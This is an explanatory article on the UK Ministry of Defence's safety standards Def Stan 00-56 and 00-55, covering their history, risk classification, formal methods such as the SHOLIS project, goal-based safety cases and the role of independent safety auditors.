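# Safety cases in UK defence: Defence Standards 00-56 and 00-55

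## What did the first versions of the two standards require?

Defence Standards 00-56 and 00-55 set out what the UK Ministry of Defence (MOD) expects of its suppliers on safety. 00-56 covers whole systems, such as a missile, a warship or a radar, and 00-55 covers the software inside them. Both appeared in April 1991 as interim standards and have changed a good deal since. The MOD declared 00-55 obsolete in 2005 and later decided to bring it back (*Re-Issuing Def Stan 00-55*, 2014).

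A Defence Standard is a numbered Ministry of Defence (MOD) document. It is not law, but it binds a supplier when a contract requires it. In a recent issue of 00-56, *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems*, the MOD disclaims liability for any use outside its own contracts. Under an MOD contract, the contractor designs and builds the system, and one person in the MOD project team, the duty holder, is responsible for its safety. The 1991 standards added an independent safety auditor, who gives an expert opinion from outside the project.

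A passenger lift illustrates the vocabulary. A hazard is a state of the system that may lead to an accident. For example, a landing door that opens when no car is behind it may lead to a fall down the shaft. The risk combines how bad that accident would be with how likely it is. An interlock that keeps the door shut costs little and prevents most of the falls, so the owner has to fit one. Each further safeguard reduces the risk by less, and at some point its cost is grossly out of proportion to the reduction. The risk is then as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Ministry of Defence policy of April 2020 also requires a risk to be tolerable, since a risk may be too expensive to reduce and still too high to accept.

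A lift's safety case is the argument that the lift, in its particular building, is safe for carrying people, together with the inspection reports and test records that support each step. It covers only the stated use, so an owner who starts moving pianos in the lift needs a new safety case. The 2007 issue of 00-56 has a similar requirement. *An Overview of the SoBP for Software*, by Menon, Hawkins and colleagues, summarises it as a structured argument, with diverse evidence, that a system is safe for a defined purpose in a defined environment.

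### Why the MOD wrote its own rules

Geary (1991), one of the MOD officials behind 00-56, explains in *Safety Management* that engineers could once judge the hazards of a simple machine by looking at it, because the mechanism was visible and design rules had grown out of past accidents. Software's workings were not visible, a trivial slip in a program could have large effects, and the technology was changing too fast for engineers to turn experience into rules. A 1986 report from ACARD, a government advisory council, had already raised public concern about software in safety-critical uses.

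Geary also complained that project committees often analysed hazards by subjective judgement and did so late, sometimes just before the MOD was due to accept the equipment. He estimated that correcting a design flaw after production typically cost 100 times as much as catching it during specification and design.

Froome (2005), in *Independent Safety Assessment of Safety Arguments*, recalls that defence also had no statutory safety regulator at the time. Outside a few special areas, such as those under the Ordnance Board and the Chief Naval Architect, projects had no objective, independent opinion on safety. The MOD still had Crown immunity, a legal protection for government bodies that it has since lost, and people in defence saw safety as largely the contractor's responsibility.

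MPs asked why the MOD did not wait for an international standard for safety-related software that was already in preparation. The defence minister, Mr Sainsbury, replied that no adequate standard existed for defence equipment and that the MOD had started first (Hansard, 1989).

### From the drafts of 1989 to the interim standards

The MOD conceived 00-55 first, and Tierney (1991), in *The Evolution of Def Stan 00-55 and 00-56*, traces the development of both standards inside the MOD to the early 1980s. 00-55 was a standard for safety-critical software, which is of little use without a way to decide which software is safety critical, and 00-56 was meant to provide one. Work on 00-56 began early in 1989, and Geary says it started from the existing procedures of a large defence contractor. Adelard, a safety consultancy, wrote the text for the MOD's submarine directorate, with Froome and Robin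 Bloomfield as principal authors.

The MOD released a draft of 00-56 for public comment in mid-1989 and tried it on live projects at the same time. According to Geary, the draft oversimplified the classification of safety. The published version refined the classification and let industries with mature safety rules apply those rules instead of deep analysis. It also treated the human operator as part of the system.

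In a change specific to defence, the 1991 text also allowed a project to weigh the hazards a weapon creates against the hostile acts it guards against. A civil system usually "fails safe" by stopping or by handing control to a person. A gun that defends a ship against incoming missiles cannot do that, because if it stops, the ship may be lost with everyone aboard. The MOD issued both interim standards on 5 April 1991.

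Neither standard by itself required a safety case for every ship, vehicle and aircraft, and accounts differ on when that requirement came in. The record is clearest for ships. Under the older system, specialists inside the MOD certified that a ship was safe; *The Management of Safety of Warships*, by Chalmers and Brown, describes the Chief Naval Architect's procedure. *The Ship Safety Management System (SSMS)* (Billett, 1993) describes the system that replaced it. In December 1994, Hales's paper *Defence Standard 00-56* referred to "the requirement for a safety case for each project" under a new Ship Safety Management Office. *Assessment of warship safety case procedures* (Irvine, 1999) links the reform to the repeal of Crown immunity, after which servicemen might sue the MOD for injuries, and says that it covered all newly built warships.

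The military regime for ships began about eight years before 2002, the date some accounts give for the military regime as a whole. That date probably comes from the rulebooks of the MOD's safety offices, including the ship rulebook, which Froome cites in editions from 2002 and 2003. There is less evidence for land systems, ordnance and aircraft, and those years are best read as the latest plausible start.

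Equipment already in service had to be assessed retrospectively. Hales prints an example, a database record from about the end of 1993 on the interlocks for firing Spearfish torpedoes from Vanguard-class submarines. 00-56 had not existed during development, and the analysts found significant omissions in management responsibility and in numerical safety figures. The best verdict they could offer was "No grounds for concern".

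### How 00-56 turned a hazard into a grade

The fullest worked example of the 1991 method comes from the MOD's replacement of the central computer at the Royal Artillery's missile range in the Hebrides. *Safety Aspects of Hebrides Artillery Range Computer & Communications System Update*, by Abate, Wilkinson and Richardson, describes the project, which they advised for the Ordnance Board. The computer displays the ships and aircraft around the range, and a safety officer relies on the display when deciding whether to hold fire or destroy a missile in flight. The dangerous failure was a display that looked correct but was wrong. A blank screen would do little harm, since the officer would stop the firing at once.

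Two competing groups of contractors first listed hazards by watching the range at work, talking to its staff and drawing on a list of past incidents. They then traced how each hazard could lead to an accident, and placed the accident in one of four severity categories, from minor injury to mass death, and one of six likelihood categories. Severity and likelihood together determined the risk class.

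The project had to put its own numbers on the likelihood words. The Ordnance Board started from the line between "occasional" and "remote": an occasional failure would happen during the system's lifetime and a remote one should not. It built a logarithmic scale around that line and adjusted it by technical judgement. The result, for each firing or trial, was this:

| Likelihood per firing or trial | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
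|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (above 1 in 100,000) | A | A | A | B |
| Probable (down to 1 in 1 million) | A | A | B | C |
| Occasional (down to 1 in 10 million) | A | B | C | C |
| Remote (down to 1 in 100 million) | B | C | C | D |
| Improbable (down to 1 in 1 billion) | C | C | D | D |
| Incredible (below 1 in 1 billion) | D | D | D | D |

Class A was unacceptable. For class B, the developers had to write a formal specification, which describes the software in mathematical notation. They had to code in a safe subset of the programming language Ada, and they had to use static analysis, which examines code without running it, to verify that the code met the specification. For class C, the code only had to be suitable for static analysis, and developers did not have to verify it against a formal specification. Classes B and C both required comprehensive testing.

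So if analysts moved a catastrophic accident from "remote" to "improbable", the project no longer needed a formal specification, which saved a good deal of work. Nobody can observe rates this low, since at a thousand firings a year, one accident in 100 million firings is one in 100,000 years. Abate and colleagues concede that some of the data rested on judgement, and insist that no other project should use their figures.

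00-56 itself had another step, the safety integrity level (SIL). *Is Proof More Cost-Effective Than Testing?*, by King, Hammond and colleagues, notes that the interim issue defined four, with SIL 4 the most critical. Engineers can measure how quickly a metal part wears out, but a design error is in the program from the first day and has no effect until the right inputs arrive, so failure statistics for worn parts do not apply to it. A SIL therefore grades how rigorously the developer must work instead of giving a failure rate. This is a reasonable substitute, but it assumes that more rigorous work yields proportionately safer software, and the scheme does not test that assumption. The Hebrides project skipped SILs and tied its software methods directly to the risk class because the draft standard was still immature. Abate and colleagues asked the MOD to make the subject of integrity easier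 to understand.

Projects recorded all this in a hazard log, which Geary regarded as central to the evidence a safety assessor would want. Hales includes a specimen entry, filled with test data, for a cam that may malfunction and make a weapon fire at indiscriminate targets. The entry lists the risk class as A, the cam at level 4 and its pivot at level 3, and its notes explain why a better cam would cost too much and take too long.

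The second issue, the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (1996), replaced the interim text on 13 December 1996. Its title covered defence systems in general, whereas the interim title had confined 00-56 to the "computer and programmable electronic system elements" of equipment. In 1991 Geary thought that the standard could address most or all safety risks under a broader title. Froome (1994), in *Interim def stan 00–56*, argued that the interim issue did so despite its title.

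### What 00-55 required of software

The interim 00-55, the Ministry of Defence's *Procurement of Safety Critical Software in Defence Equipment* (1991), applied to software that a project had designated safety critical. It also applied to the tools that developers used to write and test that software, if hazard analysis showed that the tools were critical too. For example, a bug in a compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions, can produce a faulty program from correct source code.

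Chapman, in *Industrial Experience with SPARK*, lists what a developer had to do:

- specify the system's behaviour formally;
- prove properties of both the specification and the code;
- analyse the code statically for information flow, timing and memory use;
- have a fully independent team verify and validate the result;
- run formalised safety management and quality systems around the whole effort.

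This was a prescriptive standard in the plain sense: it named the methods.

The second issue of 00-55, the Ministry of Defence's *Requirements for Safety Related Software in Defence Equipment* (1997), widened the scope from safety-critical software to all safety-related software. Evidence from the software's development now also contributed to the safety case for the whole system. So by August 1997, any project with 00-55 in its contract assumed that a system safety case existed.

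### The dispute over formal methods

Most of the public argument about the two standards concerned the requirement to use formal methods. In April 1989 Mr Sainsbury told Parliament that consultation would settle how far formal methods would be mandatory (Hansard). The drafts followed, and Tierney describes their release as controversial. The requirement stayed in the interim standard, which *Requirements for Defence Standard 00–55* (Bradley, 1993) described as mandating formal methods across a large and influential part of British industry.

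Software suppliers objected that the level of formality was unrealistic with the technology of the day. Chapman recalls that they usually complained that proof needed a doctorate in mathematics and that no effective tools existed. *Formal Methods Use and Relevance for the Development of Safety* accepts that the methods are valuable in principle but warns of theoretical limits. It adds that when a project succeeds, it is hard to isolate the reason. This makes it harder to justify a standard that makes one technique compulsory.

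The argument for proof is that it covers all of a program's possible inputs, while testing covers only some. Proof can also begin before any code exists, when mistakes cost less to fix. The two camps were divided largely over the empirical questions of whether an ordinary industrial team could do this at a tolerable cost and whether it would find faults that other methods missed.

### SHOLIS

Chapman calls the Ship Helicopter Operating Limits Information System (SHOLIS) the first system to attempt all the requirements of the interim 00-55. SHOLIS tells a ship's crew whether a helicopter can safely take off or land. It compares sensor readings with the limits for each type of helicopter and sounds an alarm when conditions exceed them. Praxis Critical Systems, a British software firm, wrote the software. The team applied SIL 4, the highest safety integrity level, to every part whose failure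 could lead to the loss of an aircraft.

The program had about 14,000 executable statements. The team wrote its specification in Z, a mathematical notation, and its code in SPARK, a restricted version of Ada designed for analysis. Two engineers produced roughly 150 proofs about the Z documents by hand, with some help from tools. The proofs filled 500 pages. The engineers checked, for instance, that the specified operations did not contradict each other and that the alarm sounded outside the limits. They also checked that it stayed silent within the limits, because a false alarm might stop a helicopter from landing safely.

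For the code proofs, the programmers annotated each critical procedure with what must be true before it runs and what must be true afterwards. A tool turned these annotations into small theorems and generated others to rule out run-time errors, such as division by zero, throughout the program. Software automatically proved 6,800 of the about 9,000 theorems. Engineers dealt with the rest, nearly always using an interactive proof tool and in a few cases by informal argument.

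The whole project took 19 person-years and recorded 330 faults. *Fault Breakdown*, a university seminar slide, gives the shares for each checking phase, in percentages of all faults and all effort:

| Phase | Faults found (%) | Effort (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Specification proof | 16 | 2.5 |
| Unit testing | 15.75 | 25 |
| Integration testing | 1.25 | 1 |
| Code proof | 5.25 | 4.5 |
| System validation testing | 21.5 | 9.5 |
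| Acceptance testing | 1.25 | 1.5 |

*The Value of Verification*, an earlier conference paper by King, Hammond and colleagues, has nearly the same figures, with unit testing at 16%. Its figures include any error that required a change, whereas the later paper's include only errors that could have ended up in the delivered system. Specification proof found about 53 faults with half a person-year of work, while unit testing, which checks each piece of code separately, found about 52 with nearly five person-years.

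The order of the phases partly explains this ratio. A project finds each fault only once, so each phase can find only the faults that earlier phases missed. Specification proof had the advantage of being the first verification phase, although two teams had already reviewed the document. Code proof was at a disadvantage because much of the unit testing came before it. King and colleagues sampled the faults found in unit testing and confirmed that code proof would have caught those too.

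The same paper includes a fairer comparison, because the provers and the independent test team worked on the same specification at the same time. The test team put in similar effort and wrote some 300 pages of test cases. The provers found 50 faults in the specification and the test writers found four. The test writers' main job was to write tests, so the comparison is not quite even, but the order of the work cannot explain the gap. King and colleagues say the provers found more because nobody can prove something about a specification without understanding exactly what it means.

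The effort that proof required is more debatable, because King and colleagues' figures leave out the writing of the Z specification, on the ground that Praxis would have written one anyway. A firm that would not have done so should count some of that effort. If the entire specification phase, 5% of the effort, is included, specification proof finds about as many faults per unit of effort as system validation testing, and still more than three times as many as unit testing. These figures suggest that the suppliers were wrong to claim that proof was impractical, at least for a program of this size and structure. SHOLIS ran as a single process on a single processor, and King and colleagues doubt that as much proof would have been possible on a heavily distributed system.

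Proof did not replace testing either. Testers found faults in two small but critical calculations where the SPARK tools could not reason precisely about rounding. System validation found errors in the requirements themselves, which a proof that code matches its specification cannot reveal. King and colleagues had not analysed how serious the faults from each phase were, and they say that 330 faults on one project are not enough to settle the matter. Three of the four worked for Praxis, which owned the SPARK tools.

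A separate verification team, also from Praxis, reviewed a sample of the Z proofs and found only typographical errors. The MOD, for which the formal work was intended, inspected none of the proofs.

Requiring a method does not ensure that a team uses it well. Chapman describes a second, unnamed SIL 4 project whose team chose SPARK to satisfy its regulatory requirements. The team generated ordinary code from a design tool and planned to convert it to SPARK after testing. The conversion forced late changes, progress slowed, and the integrated system did not meet its requirements.

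## Why did the MOD make 00-56 goal-based, and why did 00-55 return?

Prescriptive standards can lead to token compliance, as on the second SPARK project, and they can also exclude good products. Suppose a commercial operating system has run for years in civil aircraft, but its makers never wrote a formal specification. Nobody can go back and develop it the way 00-55 prescribed, so the MOD would have to reject it, waive the requirement or pay for a new operating system.

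Firms with civil customers also had to follow other rules. DO-178B (1992) covered software in civil aircraft, and IEC 61508, from the late 1990s, covered programmable safety systems in general. Work that satisfied either one did not automatically satisfy 00-55. The MOD meanwhile kept adding standards, including 00-58 (1996), on a method for finding hazards, and 00-54 (1999), on safety-related hardware.

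*Evolution of the UK Defence Safety Standards* (McDermid, 2003) attributes the proposals for change to industry's experience with the standards and to an MOD process called Standards Breakthrough. It cites a 2001 survey by the consultancy Frazer-Nash, which covered three of the standards, and a two-day workshop that November.

The result was Issue 3 of 00-56, an interim standard dated 17 December 2004. Hamilton (2005), in *A New Concept in Defence Safety Standards*, describes it as a move away from mandating specific processes. Suppliers now had to justify their systems with explicit arguments and compelling evidence. Hamilton thought the new flexibility would help most with systems that contained commercial off-the-shelf components. But suppliers and MOD buyers would need new skills to construct and judge the arguments. The MOD declared 00-55 obsolete on 29 April 2005, and 00-56 then had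 to cover software as well.

### What Issue 4 required

Issue 4, dated 1 June 2007, clarified the text and dropped the interim label. The Ministry of Defence put the mandatory requirements in Part 1, which has 18 pages. Part 2 has 82 pages of guidance, which contractors did not have to follow.

Under clause 9.1, the contractor produced a safety case on behalf of the duty holder. Its argument and evidence had to make a "compelling, comprehensible and valid" case for safety in the stated use and environment. A logically sound argument could therefore fail if the people who had to accept the risk could not follow it.

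A system counted as safe only once someone had demonstrated that its risks were ALARP and at least tolerable, so a harmless system with no supporting evidence did not qualify. The ALARP comparison counted lost defence capability as well as money against a safeguard, so a contractor could argue against one that would, for example, make a vehicle too slow under fire.

Clauses 9.5 and 11.3 required the argument and evidence for a system to be in proportion to its potential risk, its complexity and the unfamiliarity of the circumstances. Potential risk meant the risk before any safeguards, so a contractor could not justify a thin safety case by citing a safeguard whose effectiveness the case was supposed to establish. The evidence for each safeguard also had to match the risk reduction that the contractor claimed for it.

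Clause 11.3.2 required diverse evidence, so that an error in one item would not undermine the whole argument. For instance, ten tests on a rig with a faulty sensor may all be wrong in the same way. The contractor had to agree the strategy for diversity with the duty holder.

Clause 10.7 required the contractor to try first to eliminate the hazard, then to reduce the risk by engineering, and only then to rely on measures based on human factors, such as training and warnings. If a risk was ALARP but still unacceptable, the contractor and the duty holder had to agree what to do next.

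The contractor chose the techniques for finding hazards and estimating risks, and had to show that they were suitable. A bidder could also propose departing from a requirement, but the parties could agree to drop one only if this harmed neither the system's safety nor the evidence that the system was safe.

Clause 13.6 required the contractor to record and analyse data from service in order to validate the safety case and, where appropriate, strengthen it. If the data might refute the case, the contractor had to establish the true situation and act if the refutation held. Menon and colleagues quote a passage from the guidance that people should also challenge the safety case throughout the system's life "in an attempt to refute" it. That passage is not in Part 1, so actively searching for counter-evidence was advised but not required.

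### A worked example

In this invented example, an electronic controller works the brakes of an army truck. A dangerous failure occurs when the driver presses the pedal and the controller does not apply the brakes. The safety requirement is less than one dangerous failure per million operating hours.

Testing alone cannot realistically show this. If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). For 95% confidence, the test must be long enough that a controller averaging one dangerous failure per million hours would have only a 5% chance of completing it without one. Setting e^(−T/1,000,000) equal to 0.05 gives T = 1,000,000 × ln 20, or about 3 million hours. If the whole fleet logs 20,000 hours a year, the test takes 150 years. If one dangerous failure occurs during the test, the required time rises to about 4.7 million hours, or 237 years.

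The test hours must also resemble real use, and the software must stay the same throughout. Five years of trials without a failure, or 100,000 hours, would support a claim of only about one failure in 33,000 hours, which is 30 times the failure rate the requirement allows.

The contractor can make the task easier by changing the design. Clause 10.7 puts engineering ahead of driver training, so suppose the contractor fits a separate hydraulic backup. If the backup fails no more than once in 100 emergencies, the controller is allowed to fail once in 10,000 hours. Showing both figures with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 failure-free hours for the controller, or 18 months of fleet use, and 299 successful trials in a row for the backup. The calculation assumes that nothing, such as a flood or a maintenance error, disables both systems at once. Engineers can search for such common causes, but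 they must judge whether they have found them all.

If the truck has no room for a backup, the controller has to meet the original requirement alone, and the contractor needs several kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | What it supports | What someone must judge |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that the code orders braking whenever the pedal signal arrives | The program's logic is right for every input | Whether the specification is right, and whether the compiler and chip behave as assumed |
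| Analysis of sensors, wiring and chip, using past failure rates | Worn or broken parts will rarely stop the brakes | Whether rates from other equipment apply to this truck |
| Trials in heat, cold and mud | The controller works in conditions that the analysts may have missed | Whether the trials cover the conditions that matter |
| Service records from a civilian truck with the same controller | Dangerous failures are rare over millions of hours | Whether civilian driving is similar enough, and whether drivers reported every failure |

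The Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2007), a procedure for project teams, allows for this mixture. It lists factual, historical, analytical, test and judgemental information as admissible.

No formula combines the four rows into one failure rate. Ten million civilian hours without a failure would meet the 3-million-hour target three times over, but only if those hours count as representative. The rows are also not fully independent. If the specification leaves out what should happen when the pedal sensor sends two conflicting signals, the proof will not reveal the omission, and neither will any test that engineers derived from the same specification.

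The Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees*, a guide to drawing safety arguments as diagrams, generally ranks proof and repeatable measurement as the best evidence, followed by statistics, independent review, and finally indirect evidence such as the process the developers followed. The guide also warns that a poorly made diagram can make an argument seem more rigorous than it is, because reviewers find it easier to check the argument in front of them than to notice what is missing.

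Suppose a truck fails to brake in its fleet's first year of service. If the controller met the requirement, the chance of any such failure in 20,000 hours would be about 2%. The failure is therefore strong evidence against the safety case, while a year without one would have added almost no support. For claims about very rare events, handling contrary data under clause 13.6 matters more than accumulating hours without failure.

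### The missing guidance for software

Issue 4 left software suppliers to work out how much evidence was enough. Menon and colleagues say that many projects felt the lack of clear guidance, and give the example of the Chinook Mark 3 helicopter, whose MOD project team had difficulty determining whether the engine control and cockpit display software was safe.

Suppliers with civil products also needed to know how far their existing paperwork would count. In *Defence Standard 00-56 Issue 4 and Civil Standards*, Evans and Kelly (2008) compared Issue 4 with IEC 61508 and with DO-178B and its companion documents. They looked for hazard and risk management, evidence in proportion to risk and complexity, traceable arguments, and safety management.

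The MOD asked the Software Systems Engineering Initiative, in which the University of York took part, to fill the gap. An interim Standard of Best Practice followed in August 2009. Menon and colleagues, who include McDermid, wrote the overview of it. In their scheme, a software safety argument has to show that:

- the safety requirements are complete and accurate;
- the software satisfies them;
- each requirement can be traced to a hazard and down through the design to the code;
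- the software and its development are sound enough for people to trust the evidence.

Their central idea is the assurance deficit, a gap in knowledge that reduces confidence in a claim. In the truck example, missing information about how civilians drove their trucks would be an assurance deficit. The team first asks how much the whole argument depends on the claim, and then how much the missing information could change confidence in it. A deficit with a negligible effect needs no more work, while one with a very large effect is intolerable whatever it would cost to remove. For deficits in between, the team may leave the gap only if the cost of closing it would be out of proportion to the benefit.

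This applies the logic of ALARP to confidence instead of risk, so Menon and colleagues call it "As Confident As Reasonably Practicable". It gives engineers a way to discuss evidence that they cannot express as a failure rate. For example, they can ask whether another month of analysis would teach them more than another month of trials.

Managers then decide whether to continue, add safety work, repeat earlier steps or stop the development. Experts advise them on whether the evidence is technically sufficient, but managers may make the final decision.

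Even with the York method, a supplier could not know in advance what would be enough. Menon and colleagues explain that a deficit may be negligible in one system and intolerable in another, so each project has to adapt their model arguments and justify the result. They also gave no explicit guidance on how to develop the software, because that would have conflicted with the goal-based approach. A supplier who wanted to know how much testing the MOD would accept had to follow a procedure for working that out with the MOD. This is reasonable because projects differ, but it takes time and expertise, and two competent teams may reach different answers. The researchers expected to refine and validate the method in later versions.

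### Why the MOD reissued 00-55

Graham Jolliffe's paper *Re-Issuing Def Stan 00-55* gives the MOD's reasons for bringing the software standard back. People had expected 00-56 to provide guidance on developing and buying safety-related software, and several attempts to supply it had failed. The obsolete 00-55 was still among the most downloaded defence standards. The MOD also wanted clarity and consistency in its own purchasing. The download figures do not show that readers wanted compulsory formal methods back. Some may have been maintaining old systems, and others may have wanted a document that told them what to do.

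The new 00-55 appeared as an interim Issue 3 in December 2014, followed by Issue 4 in April 2016 and Issue 5, *Requirements for Safety of Programmable Elements (PE) in Defence Systems* (2021), on 28 July 2021. Issue 5 was still the MOD's reference in February 2026, when the MOD updated *Software and Programmable Hardware* (2026), its code of practice for software in weapons and explosives.

A programmable element is software or programmable hardware, such as a chip whose logic a designer can configure. The MOD admits in the code of practice that nobody outside the ministry uses the term. The 1997 text covered only software and its supporting tools. The wider scope makes sense because designers can now implement the same function in software or programmable hardware, and either can contain design errors.

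The reissued standard starts from objectives. The MOD's procurement organisation, Defence Equipment and Support (DE&S), had already published the principles behind them in DE&S's *Safety Management Guidance for Software Only Projects* (2014). They came from Issue 5 of 00-56. In the 2021 text, the contractor must:

1. define safety requirements that manage the element's contribution to hazards in the wider system;
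2. preserve the intent of those requirements as designers break them down into detail;
3. demonstrate that the element satisfies them;
4. identify and mitigate its hazardous behaviour, including any that arises from data;
5. establish confidence in proportion to the element's contribution to risk;
6. address the safety consequences of elements that adapt their behaviour.

DE&S's staff bulletin *Defence Standards 00-56, 00-55 and 00-27* (2015) lists the interim issue's five objectives. The sixth was added later.

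### How it uses civil standards

The MOD's policy is to use civil standards where possible and military ones only where necessary. A contractor therefore proposes a published standard for the development process and agrees it with the accountable person, the MOD official responsible for the system's safety. Issue 5 gives instructions for adopting three routes, listed here in the MOD's order of preference: IEC 61508; DO-178B or its successor DO-178C; and DO-254, which covers electronic hardware in aircraft. The two aviation routes also require ARP4754, a guide to developing aircraft systems.

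A contractor who follows these instructions does not need a separate evaluation of the chosen standard, because the 00-55 committee has already evaluated it. A contractor who prefers another standard has to show how it meets the objectives and how the project will make up any shortfall, and the evaluators then assess that proposal. In either case, experts independent of the design organisation check the finished element against 00-55 and the chosen standard.

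Civil standards do not always fit military equipment, and Issue 5 calls the difference the "military delta". The Military Aviation Authority (MAA), which regulates military flying, gives an example in its *Review and amendment of Part 13 Sections 1.7 and 1.8* (2015). Designers of civil aircraft arrange their systems so that a failure in one critical software function should not destroy the aircraft. Some military aircraft lack the independence between systems that this requires, so the same software may need a different system design, a higher level of assurance or extra checks. The MAA also notes that DO-178 and DO-254 do not explicitly cover security, whereas the new 00-55 requires contractors to deal with cyber threats to safety.

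The MAA let software developed under the 1997 edition of 00-55 stay under that edition if the developers continued to meet its requirements, even where a project was extending an existing system. The MAA reasoned that developers who switch to unfamiliar methods may introduce new errors.

Issue 5 applies to off-the-shelf products as well as new ones, which addresses the complaint about the older rules. The contractor still needs to know enough about the wider system to work out what effects a failure would have. Where that knowledge is incomplete, the contractor must record its assumptions and validate them if possible, and may have to monitor them once the equipment is in use.

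An element that cannot credibly contribute to a hazard needs no further work under the standard, if the MOD agrees. The 2014 DE&S guidance has eight questions for deciding this about software, including whether the system could become hazardous if the software supplied "corrupt but credible data", which was the dangerous failure on the Hebrides range. A single "yes" makes the software safety related, however improbable the hazard.

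### Prescription by another route

The main difference from the 1990s is that the MOD no longer writes its own detailed requirements for developing software. It now sets objectives and takes most of the process from civil standards, though a contractor may justify an alternative. Many contractors will still find the current standard fairly prescriptive, because the MOD prefers an established civil standard and has already decided how to adopt three of them.

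Grades of rigour have returned in the same way. In the 2026 code of practice, the MOD explains that most of the civil standards divide their activities into levels, and that the severity of a hazard determines how much work the developer must do. It calls a rigorous development process the only viable way to mitigate hazards from bugs, because most programs are too complex to test completely. Yet the MOD's guide to safety arguments ranks evidence about process last. These positions are partly compatible, because a civil process also produces tests, reviews and analyses of the product. But a contractor who relies mainly on having followed the process is making the same untested assumption about rigour that the SILs of 1991 were based on.

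Problems with safety evidence have continued since the reissue. In the code of practice, the MOD says the two requirements projects most often overlook before signing a contract are to agree which civil standard to use and to agree how much safety evidence the contractor will provide, and in what depth. The MOD warns that when projects skip the second, the evidence they receive is likely to be poor or missing.

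## What does an independent safety auditor do?

The independent safety auditor, a person or team, judges whether the argument and evidence in a system's safety case are sound.

Froome and Robin Bloomfield drafted the role for the 1991 issue of 00-56, basing it on their experience in the nuclear industry. During the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, they worked in the health and safety department of the Central Electricity Generating Board, which ran the power stations of England and Wales. The department scrutinised safety independently of the operating staff, up to board level, and dealt with the government's nuclear inspectors. Defence had no equivalent inspectors, so the new role was also to include some of a regulator's work.

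The drafts called the independent safety auditor an "independent safety assessor". The committee overseeing the two standards changed "assessor" to "auditor" at a late stage, and Froome says the scope of the role has confused people ever since. An auditor in the ordinary sense checks whether people followed their plans, so a contractor could refuse to hand over the data behind its failure rates on the ground that analysing data is not auditing. Froome considers such a refusal unacceptable if the auditor judges the data essential to the safety argument.

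### Auditing, assessing and advising

In the earlier example of an invented army truck, the hydraulic backup brake had to work in 299 trials in a row. Auditing means checking that the contractor ran all 299 trials, followed the written procedure and used qualified staff. Assessing means judging whether the trials show that the backup works. If every trial took place on a dry road, the contractor could pass the audit and still have weak evidence. Advising means telling the contractor what to do about the weak evidence.

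Froome argues that the role has to include assessment because safety is a property of the equipment, not of the process that produced it. His slides, *New MoD ISA Guidelines*, cover guidance he helped to write for the Ministry of Defence (MOD) and describe traditional auditing as a fairly small part of the work. The MOD took the same view in Issue 4 of 00-56, which defines the auditor's task as checking that safety activities follow the plans and that their outputs are "correct, valid and fit for purpose". Issue 8 keeps this wording.

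But practice has varied. *The Use of Independent Safety Auditors in DE&S* (DE&S, 2011) explains that auditors in the MOD's nuclear programmes examined only processes, while other specialists assessed the technical case. The military aviation rules of the time also separated the two tasks.

An auditor who helps to write the safety argument will later have to judge their own work, so the MOD's guidance forbids auditors to contribute to the argument or to give specific advice. They may give general advice that they would give to any broadly similar project. Froome says contractors often ask the auditor to rewrite an unsatisfactory part of the safety documents. The auditor should decline, but can point to a published standard or a similar project that shows how to do it. Auditors also need to explain their objections, because it doesn't help to say only that something is unacceptable.

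The ISA Working Group's *Code of Practice for Independent Safety Assessors (ISAs)* (2012) gives examples of both kinds of advice. The Institution of Engineering and Technology and three other professional bodies support the group. Under the code, an auditor may explain the consequences of choosing a technology but should not say which technology to choose. In practice the difference can be small. If an auditor explains that one of two sensors will be very hard to justify, the contractor will probably buy the other.

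The move to goal-based standards made this problem worse. Froome expected Issue 3 of 00-56 to need much more interpretation than the older prescriptive standards, and thought auditors would play a key role in interpreting it. DE&S recommends that projects hire separate consultants when they need detailed advice, because an adviser has an interest in the advice succeeding. It also tells projects to avoid the abbreviation "ISA", which people may read as "independent safety adviser".

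### Working through a safety argument

Froome organises the audit around the safety argument itself. At the top level, a typical argument makes four claims:

1. The safety requirements correctly capture what "safe" means for this system.
2. The system meets those requirements.
3. The contractor, the buyer and the users will keep the system safe throughout its life.
4. The assumptions behind the safety case are valid.

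Many safety cases do not state their argument explicitly, so the auditor has to reconstruct it from the documents before judging whether it is complete and correct.

For the claim about requirements, Froome lists checks on four supporting items:

| Item | What the auditor does |
|---|---|
| Safety requirements in the contract | Reviews whether they are correct, complete, consistent, achievable and lawful, and whether the contract covers the evidence that later arguments will need |
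| Analysis behind the requirements | Checks the analysis, reviews the reports, audits the process against the safety plan and attends the analysts' meetings |
| Criteria for acceptable risk | Compares them with the safety plan, official guidance, industry standards and the criteria of similar projects |
| Description of the system and its surroundings | Checks that a reader could understand the safety argument from it |

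Mistakes in the contract affect all later work. The auditor's check of the contract is also the most likely to come too late, because an auditor appointed after the contract is signed can only report that the MOD did not ask for the necessary evidence.

The auditor may test the claim that the system meets its requirements by carrying out separate analyses instead of only reading the contractor's. Froome's examples are building a model to estimate hardware or software reliability, and analysing human factors to check that the requirements are still met when people operate the equipment. A separate analysis can expose an error that the auditor would miss by only reading the original, unless both analyses use the same faulty data.

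DE&S's model contract for auditors lists further work on the evidence, which may include attending trials, tracing evidence to its source and interviewing staff. The auditor also checks that the safeguards in the hazard log exist in the design, the operating and maintenance procedures and the training courses. For instance, if the log records a warning in the driver's manual, someone should check that the manual contains it.

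The auditor reviews ALARP arguments separately. If the contractor relies on established good practice, the auditor considers whether that practice is relevant and up to date. If the contractor argues from first principles, the auditor considers whether the data are justified and how much the conclusion would change if they were wrong.

To check the claim about keeping the system safe, the auditor has to look beyond the contractor. DE&S wants the auditor to examine the MOD project team and the military users as well, and to shift attention between them as the project develops. The MOD usually leads the safety work at the start, the supplier leads during design and manufacture, and the users take on a critical share once the equipment is in service. An auditor would also ask what supports the assumption in the truck's safety case that no single event, such as a flood, would disable both the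 controller and the backup.

The auditor observes meetings where the project team identifies hazards or accepts risks, but takes no part in the decisions. The auditor logs each problem and tracks it until someone resolves it, and normally issues formal reports before major milestones, such as the start of trials or entry into service. Under the model contract, the contractor and the MOD project manager receive each report at the same time, which makes it harder for either to have a finding softened before the other sees it.

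An auditor can face a very large amount of material. Froome cites Bowman, the MOD's secure digital communications system, which involved more than a hundred interdependent safety cases with extremely tight deadlines. No auditor could repeat every analysis on such a project, so the audit depends heavily on choosing well what to examine.

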